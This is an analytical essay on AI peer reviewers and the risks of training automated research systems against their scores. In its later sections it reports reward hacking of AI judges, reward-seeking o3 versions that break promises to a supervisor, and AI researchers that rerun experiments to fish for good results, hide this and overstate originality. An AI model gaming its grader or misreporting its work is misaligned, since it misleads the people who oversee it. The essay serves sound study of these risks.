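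Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published a newer version in *Nature* in March 2026. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a preprint by the same team, describe how its reviewer works. It uses o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

1. The program gives the model the paper as a PDF, along with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It tells the model that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
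2. The model fills in a review form. It summarises the paper, lists strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns, and scores soundness, presentation and contribution. It also gives an overall score from 1 to 10, says how confident it is, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
3. The program repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
4. The model reads all five in the role of an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs up the reviews at a conference, and makes the final decision.

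The team compared these decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. The model's training data might have included the outcomes for papers from 2017 to 2024, so the team also tested it on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be included. The figures for human reviewers come from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers.

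In the table, a false acceptance is a paper that the conference rejected and the reviewer would have accepted, and a false rejection is the reverse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so a reviewer that rejects every paper scores 50%.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
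| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| 2024 version, ICLR 2022 papers | 66% | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| 2026 version, ICLR 2017–2024 papers | 65% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| 2026 version, ICLR 2025 papers | 63% | 66% | 52% | 17% |

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer had the same balanced accuracy as the second human committee but made the opposite kind of error. It accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first committee had accepted.

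When screening an automated researcher's papers, accepting bad ones, as the program often does, is a worse error than rejecting good ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the program would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. A human committee would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% would be good. The team could make the program stricter by requiring a higher overall score, as it did in 2024, but the program would then reject more good papers.

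Sakana AI announced that its AI reviewer matches human performance and that its F1 score exceeds the agreement between humans. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The program scored 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the human committees scored 0.49. But F1 rises with the share of papers that were accepted, which was 44% in this ICLR sample and about 26% in the NeurIPS experiment. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the ICLR sample would have scored 0.61. With the NeurIPS acceptance rate, the program's error rates would give an F1 of about 0.50, nearly the same as the human score. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact, because the two conferences received different papers.

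The 2024 paper also reported that the program's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14 with each other. As with the Italian formula, comparing the program with an average gives it an advantage. If each paper had three or four reviewers, the program's correlation with a single reviewer would have been about 0.11 or 0.12, slightly below the 0.14 between two humans.

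### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its own decisions depend on who does the reviewing. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process:

| | Committee 1: accept | Committee 1: reject |
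|---|---|---|
| Committee 2: accept | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2: reject | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Because each accepted only about a quarter of the papers, this meant that each rejected half of the papers the other had accepted.

The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Again, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In the 23% figure, 118 papers count as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without these papers the disagreement rises to 27%, the source of the 73% accuracy in Sakana's comparison.

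These are decisions by whole committees, so individual reviewers must agree even less. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers should correlate at

correlation between averages = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In 2021 the committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. With three reviewers per committee, that implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers, close to the agreement between Italian reviewers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines. When one reviewer had scored one paper above another, a second reviewer ranked them the same way 61% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, that implies a similar correlation of about 0.34.

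Cortes and Lawrence's own estimate is more optimistic. Their statistical model attributes half of the variation in scores to opinions particular to each reviewer. But if all reviewers shared the other half, the two committees' three-reviewer averages should have correlated at 0.75, and they correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make their scores more alike than those of independent experts.

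Some of the disagreement is harmless. In a short 2021 survey of the chairs responsible for disputed papers, 48% of answers described the paper as borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed, and a better reviewer would have changed the decision.

### Why matching decisions is a weak test

Tests against past decisions count an AI reviewer as wrong when it contradicts the committee, even if it found an incorrect proof that the committee missed. A program that had only learned which topics and writing styles tend to get accepted could also score as well as one that understood the papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, add that two reviews can reach the same verdict while criticising entirely different things.

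It is also unclear how well the decisions measure a paper's value. Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received seven years later. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the result gives little reason to train a program to reproduce the committees' scores for accepted papers.

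Consistency is not a much better test. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees had, and took this as a sign that the models provide a more reliable signal of quality. But Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees would agree with each other and still be wrong if both accepted papers according to the number of references.

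*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers have different expertise, so their errors partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data are likely to have the same biases. Human reviewers also share some biases, such as favouring famous authors or fashionable topics, so the difference is one of degree. Measuring it requires looking at what reviewers write.

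### Trials at conferences

The first large trial used AI to improve human reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 reviews to be checked by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, then sent private suggestions to the reviewer. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

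Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues drew the pairs from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure applies to the most favorable cases. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with selected reviews and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviews became clearer without noticeably changing the decisions, which is unsurprising because the system did not look for new faults in the papers.

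AI systems were the main authors of every paper at the Agents4Science conference in October 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe the review process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Three models scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with the highest averages then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

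The three models differed widely in severity. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.2. Their scores correlated at 0.48 on average, higher than the estimates for two human reviewers. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores typically differed from the human expert's by 0.9 points and Gemini's by 2.7 points, more than half the length of the scale. Gemini described one paper as groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones.

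The selection of papers exaggerates this leniency somewhat, because the experts read only papers that the models had rated highly. No human expert read the other 174 submissions, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to give every paper in full review an AI-written review alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues' system examined each of the 22,977 papers in five stages, covering argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it critiqued its own draft before finishing. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews were clearly labelled and contained no score or recommendation.

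In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

The mix of respondents probably biased the comparison in the AI's favour. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and an author has more reason than a committee member to resent a human reviewer who can recommend rejection. The differences in favour of AI were larger among authors. All respondents also knew which reviews were AI-written. Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably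 have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their assessment of the paper.

In 2026 ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran a randomised experiment and a survey on the use of AI in peer review. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the conference received 24,661 submissions and had 17,886 reviewers, including authors required to review because they had submitted papers.

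When reviewers use AI without disclosing it, AI and human reviews become harder to compare. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, which flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. If that is roughly right, reviews sampled from a recent conference are no longer a purely human baseline.

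King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were which, usually chose the AI reviews, as did an AI model acting as judge. The editors' opinion is stronger evidence because an AI judge may share the AI reviewer's preferences.

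Smaller comparisons have produced conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts King and Worthington's result as evidence that AI can help authors improve a paper, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. An editor can also prefer a review because its criticisms are clear, thorough and constructive, without checking whether they are true.

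### Finding errors that are known to be there

Researchers can test error detection directly by planting mistakes in papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) includes typical examples, such as a speed-up changed from 2.25 to 2.5 times while the correct figure stayed in the results, and a p-value of 0.08 added to a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another. A harder case was a sentence rewritten to say that a model was trained and tested on the same data, although another section described separate datasets.

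Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. An AI model given a single request for a review caught 43% of them, and the full system used at AAAI-26 caught 64%. The full system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%), where the final review sometimes left out problems that an earlier stage had found. AI models created the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the test may over-represent mistakes that models recognise easily.

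For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using different systems catches many of the errors that a single one misses. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false.

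An inserted error often contradicts something elsewhere in the paper, and a program that compares every sentence with every other has a good chance of detecting it. A deletion may leave no contradiction, and many serious flaws in real research resemble deletions, such as a control experiment that nobody ran or participants whom the authors dropped without saying so. Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, so the 71% detection rate on the test can't be taken as the rate for actual research.

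These two tests covered only AI systems, and the evidence on people is more indirect. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended acceptance. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes at least 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers that cited nonexistent sources, although each paper had passed review by three to five people. Software can check references with much less effort than people can. Agents4Science searched the web for every reference in its submissions and found at least one doubtful reference in more than half of the submissions.

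Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter as much as detection because a reviewer could catch every error by objecting to every sentence. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured them by running AI reviewers on astrophysics and machine learning papers without planted errors and having a panel judge each objection. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's objections were clearly false, except for two systems with openly available weights. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems.

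Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Of those raised by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An editor could reasonably act on most AI criticisms of a paper's experiments, but would need a mathematician or a computer-checked proof to confirm an alleged mistake in the equations before rejecting the paper over it.

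The best evidence that AI reviewers find real errors comes from papers that had already passed human review. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers and sampled 60 in which the checker had found at least one potentially substantive mistake. The study's own authors reviewed the 316 possible mistakes listed for these papers and confirmed 83%. They may have been inclined to agree with their program, but the result still shows that an AI reviewer can be right about mistakes in papers that referees approved.

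### Good and bad reasons for disagreement

Kim and colleagues examined such disagreements one criticism at a time. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original submissions of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals, with access to the supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists from the relevant specialties then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI and human reviews. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. The last column gives the share of criticisms that passed all three tests.

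| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but when they were right they more often raised something important. These comparisons are based on percentages, and the models were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained nearly nine. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many fully satisfactory criticisms as GPT-5.2 (544 ratings against 259). In a later test with GPT-5.4, in which an AI rated the criticisms, quality did not fall when the limit rose to 15, so the limit may not have raised the models' percentages much.

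About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, and 48% passed all three tests, the same share as for the best human reviewers. The models often did better because they did tedious work that people skip. GPT-5.2, for instance, compared a physics paper's formula with its code and showed that readers could not tell which version the researchers had used. The scientist who rated that criticism admitted that they don't regularly read the code because it takes too long.

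The scientists most often complained that a model lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, usually keep that material internal. The models also listed things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the study included a procedure to correct it. An editor can check this second kind of mistake in minutes, but recognising an unreasonable demand takes someone who knows the field.

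The models also tended to make the same criticisms as each other. Two criticisms taken from different reviews of the same paper matched 21% of the time when both reviews were by AI and 3% when both were by humans. Some of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, and two short lists of major problems will overlap more than two long ones. After allowing for length, an AI criticism still had about three times as many matches in another model's review (about 0.9 on average) as a human criticism had in another person's (about 0.3).

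Reviewers catch fewer errors together when they tend to notice the same ones. If three reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will notice it 78% of the time. If all three always notice the same flaws, the figure stays at 40%. Litvak's pooled result shows that real AI reviewers fall between these two cases, but a third model will usually contribute less than a third person.

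Kim and colleagues' study has two limits as evidence on the corrective role of review. All 82 papers were eventually published in selective journals, so the study tests how well the models criticise good research but not whether they would stop bad research. The raters' agreement was also weak once chance is taken into account. Two scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but they rated most criticisms correct, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance and kappa was only 0.28.

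With those reservations, the three models together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that passed all three tests. An automated researcher that relied on these models for its reviews would not have received the other 41%.

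## 2024 to 2026: AI researchers rewarded by an AI reviewer's score

Most tests of AI reviewers use papers that nobody wrote to impress an AI reviewer. The papers are different when developers use the reviewer's score to improve an automated researcher. Developers can have the system write many papers and keep those with the highest scores, or they can use the score as a training reward, which makes the model more likely to write papers like the high-scoring ones. Either way the score becomes a target, as citation counts did for Italian professors. The professors took a few years to respond, whereas a training run can go through thousands of scored attempts. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether that was a better experiment or a more impressive abstract, and this doesn't require any intent from the model.

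*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that look up information and write reports, lists scores from a language model as one of the two usual training rewards. The other is a fixed rule, such as whether an answer exactly matches a known one. Developers can't use such a rule to score a new research paper because there is no known answer to match.

### The best of a hundred papers

Selection inflates a score even without any training. Suppose that reviewers' scores and the papers' real quality both follow normal distributions and correlate at r. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n papers, that paper's expected position, in standard deviations above the average, is

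score = m(n)

quality = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws, which is 1.54 for 10 papers and 2.51 for 100. With r at 0.3, about the agreement between two human reviewers, the best of 100 papers looks 2.5 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.75 better. The developer still gains something by selecting. But the winning score greatly exaggerates the gain, and the exaggeration is worse if the top papers are those that happen to hit a weakness in the reviewer.

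Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, used both selection and training. Their system is old by the standards of the field, but they also had human experts read its papers. It worked as follows:

1. They trained one model, CycleReviewer, on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. It simulates several reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10.
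2. They trained a second model, CycleResearcher, on 12,696 machine-learning papers. Given a list of references, it writes a complete paper.
3. CycleResearcher wrote three papers for each list, and CycleReviewer scored them.
4. The researchers trained CycleResearcher to make the best of the three more likely and the worst less likely. They then repeated steps 3 and 4 with the improved model.

CycleResearcher made up its experimental results. Weng and colleagues openly asked for this to save the time of running experiments, but it meant the reward could not depend on whether the results were true.

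This training raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Picking the best of 100 papers raised it to 7.02, a gain about seven times as large. Three experts in language processing then each read ten of the selected papers and ten by Sakana's AI Scientist, with the authors' identities removed.

| Papers | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
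| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Accepted human papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted human papers, and people scored them 1.6 points below. In the human column, the three experts scored the selected papers, while ICLR's own reviewers, who may have been more generous, scored the accepted ones. The two columns also use different sets of accepted papers. Even so, a difference in standards seems unlikely to account for a swing of almost three points.

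CycleReviewer scored CycleResearcher's papers higher than the AI Scientist's, and the experts also judged them better, so the score still had some value. It is harder to tell how much selection improved the papers, because the experts read only selected ones. By the formula above, if CycleReviewer's scores correlated with quality at 0.5, only about half of the rise from 5.36 to 7.02 would reflect better papers.

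Newer AI reviewers can themselves be trained on scores from other AI models. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards its reviewer partly for matching the average human score and partly for another language model's ratings of its reviews, which cover technical depth and how well each criticism refers to the paper's content. If such a reviewer were then used to train an automated researcher, a bias in the language model's ratings could pass to the reviewer and then to the researcher.

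### How a judge's weaknesses come to matter

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimising a model increasingly hard against an imperfect scoring program. They used one scoring program in place of human opinion, trained others to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the scores given by the imitations kept rising, while those given by the original program rose at first and then fell.

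In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how such a split begins. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the only judge of its answers, and watched for empty answers that the judge wrongly accepted. For each type of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an empty answer took hold, the type with the highest product took hold first.

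A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of whether the model would learn to exploit it. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. If AI reviewers are similar, a reviewer that matches conference decisions well could still be a bad source of rewards. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where, as in original research, a model rarely earns a reward honestly. An accepted empty answer therefore had more influence on training.

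The study provides less evidence about how often this happens. Lyu and colleagues first taught the model to produce some empty answers, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps in control runs without this preparation. A paper also gives a reviewer much more to check than a short answer does.

A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could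 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents moved the early version's results by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. In tests on coding style, the versions' choices also matched the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test. These were intermediate versions rather than the model OpenAI released, so the figures show what reward training can do when nothing counteracts it.

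When an AI reviewer grades an automated researcher, a reward-seeking model might run a control experiment only if it expects the reviewer to look for one. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. A developer therefore can't use the reviewer's scores to distinguish the two, and would need evidence from outside the training loop.

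### Two automated researchers judged from outside

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when the data in a table have changed in character. Each question had a budget of six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

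A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the systems' drafts from the finished PDF alone and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but it mixed fatal problems with minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The systems gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports.

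Better reviews might not have fixed the papers, because the systems responded to criticism of a study's basis by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing a new experiment. David Africa, one of the two graders, said that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of this kind might serve as a training reward, because the AI reviews reliably rejected bad papers. They rightly caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The graders may also have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions.

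Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test by the research group Epoch AI that used measured results instead of opinions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the method's slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable's method produced no improvement.

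Both models had reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method scores 1.54 standard deviations above the method's true level, just as the best of ten papers does. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were. A reviewer who saw only the write-up would have had little chance of noticing.

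Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their systems dropped attractive claims when the evidence did not support them, and reported negative results. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two experiments with it, and it reported a negative finding honestly. Epoch AI had set a number to beat, which might explain the difference. But this compares single runs on different tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues had also told their systems that a conference review would decide the outcome.

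### What an AI reviewer can check

AI reviewers have an advantage in correcting papers because they can do the tedious work human referees skip, such as comparing every number in a paper with the files it came from.

AI reviewers are also improving quickly at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) needed a way to check 1,000 economics papers that their AI system had written between January and April 2026, so they drew up a list of error types and tested AI checkers on papers with a known error. The best models found about 30% of errors eighteen months earlier, five in six by February 2026 and 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

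The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error of a listed type. Checkers found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one, and bad papers usually do. Their confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers could skip human review.

AI reviewers can find more problems in a paper when they can check more than the manuscript. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three AI systems write 117 computer science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs and look up the references, average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on the system that wrote the papers. Zhang and colleagues also changed the reviewers, so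 some of the fall could be because the new ones were stricter.

The researchers' own inspection of the files is stronger evidence. They found that the reported results did not match the underlying output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's, and judged that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a similar result from December, in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects and none met all the criteria that scientists had set.

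The argument for AI correctors is therefore much stronger for reviewers that can open the files than for those that read only the write-up, as CycleReviewer and Sakana's reviewer did. The write-up is a description by the same AI researcher the reviewer is supposed to check, and carelessness, luck or deliberate deception can make it convincing.

### Ten reviews by one model

A developer might hope to remove a reviewer's errors by averaging ten reviews, but averaging leaves shared errors in place. If the errors in any two reviews of the same paper correlate at ρ, then k reviews are worth this many independent ones:

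effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviews | 10 reviews | 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the errors in reviews have a correlation of 0.5, the tenth review adds almost nothing and the next ninety add little more. The correlation between scores doesn't measure this, because scores also agree when reviewers recognise the same good papers. Ten reviews by one model differ only through randomness in its output, so a high correlation between their errors is plausible. Its exact value will depend on the model and the type of paper.

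The same problem affects the search for flaws. If each review had an independent 40% chance of catching each flaw, ten reviews would miss only 0.6% of them. But if the model can never detect 30% of flaws, such as missing control experiments, and has a 57% chance of detecting each of the others, one review still catches 40% on average, while ten reviews miss 30%. An automated researcher that revises its paper until all ten reviews are clean will have removed only the flaws the model can detect.

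If the same model writes and reviews a paper, it will probably miss the flaws it is most likely to introduce. A reviewer might also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good.

Evidence of self-preference is weaker for research papers. CycleReviewer, a retrained version of the open model Mistral-Large-2, gave its lowest average score, 5.15, to the version of CycleResearcher built on the same model. The two versions built on other models received 5.36 and 5.38. The three versions also differed in size and in how much text they could handle, so this doesn't rule out self-preference, but any such effect was too small to outweigh those differences. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude repeatedly rejected its own papers. Its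 reviews were milder than the human ones, but without its scores for human papers, it is unclear whether it was lenient only towards its own work or towards all papers.

Training an author model on a reviewer's scores could produce the same bias even when the two models come from different families. If the reviewer gives higher scores to difficult prose, as ChatGPT seems to, an author model from another company will learn to write difficult prose. Choosing a reviewer from a different family does not prevent the author model from adapting to it.

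### Checks with different blind spots

Adding a reviewer from another model family helps with errors peculiar to one family. In the example above, where one model overlooks 30% of flaws, a second model with equally large but unrelated blind spots would leave 9% overlooked by both. If the second model shared two thirds of the first's blind spots, both would overlook 20%. Lyu and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since their seven judges differed widely in which empty answers they accepted, and one accepted almost none. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and a second reviewer that reads only the manuscript still can't detect a fabricated result.

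The second reviewer is most useful if its scores are left out of the reward, because otherwise the author model can adapt to both reviewers at once. Patching a known weakness has a similar limit. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of empty answer in four runs, another kind took hold in each.

Rerunning the experiments checks a paper's results without relying on anyone's opinion of the write-up. It catches invented results, numbers that don't match the output and lucky runs. A useless method that looked good because it was the best of ten will, on average, fall back to its true level in a fresh run. Rerunning would not have caught the main faults in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues examined. One of their systems supplied a script to reproduce all its results, but such a script reproduces an experiment even if the data were badly chosen.

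The rerun should also use newly written code where possible, because measuring software can be wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced a 13-point gap between two AI systems on a public ranking to the grading program, which had scored only about half of one system's attempts and recorded the others as failures. Running the same program again would have reproduced the error. However, starting from scratch can cost nearly as much as the original research.

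Mathematics allows a stricter test, in which an author writes a proof in a formal language and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. Unless the program has a bug, the check doesn't become less reliable when an author model optimises against it. That reliability is especially valuable here because many of AI reviewers' objections to equations are false. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's text and that it was worth proving. The method can't establish that an experiment took place or that a dataset represents the world.

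Human experts can judge whether a question matters and whether an experiment answers it, which the other checks don't settle. They can't read every paper, so they should read a random sample. If they read only what the AI reviewer recommends, they will never find the good papers it rejects. The checkers tested by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott were also not calibrated well enough to choose which papers need a second look. If experts read 100 randomly chosen papers and find serious flaws in 15, the true rate among all the papers is probably between 8% and 22%, even if there are many thousands of them, as long as the experts judged the sample correctly. Repeating the audit after each round of training would show whether quality is rising along with the AI reviewer's scores.

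A random audit of 100 papers can easily miss rare problems. If 1% of papers are fraudulent, the sample will contain none of them 37% of the time. Human experts also disagree about quality, so each sampled paper needs more than one reader. A larger sample won't remove the biases that experts share.
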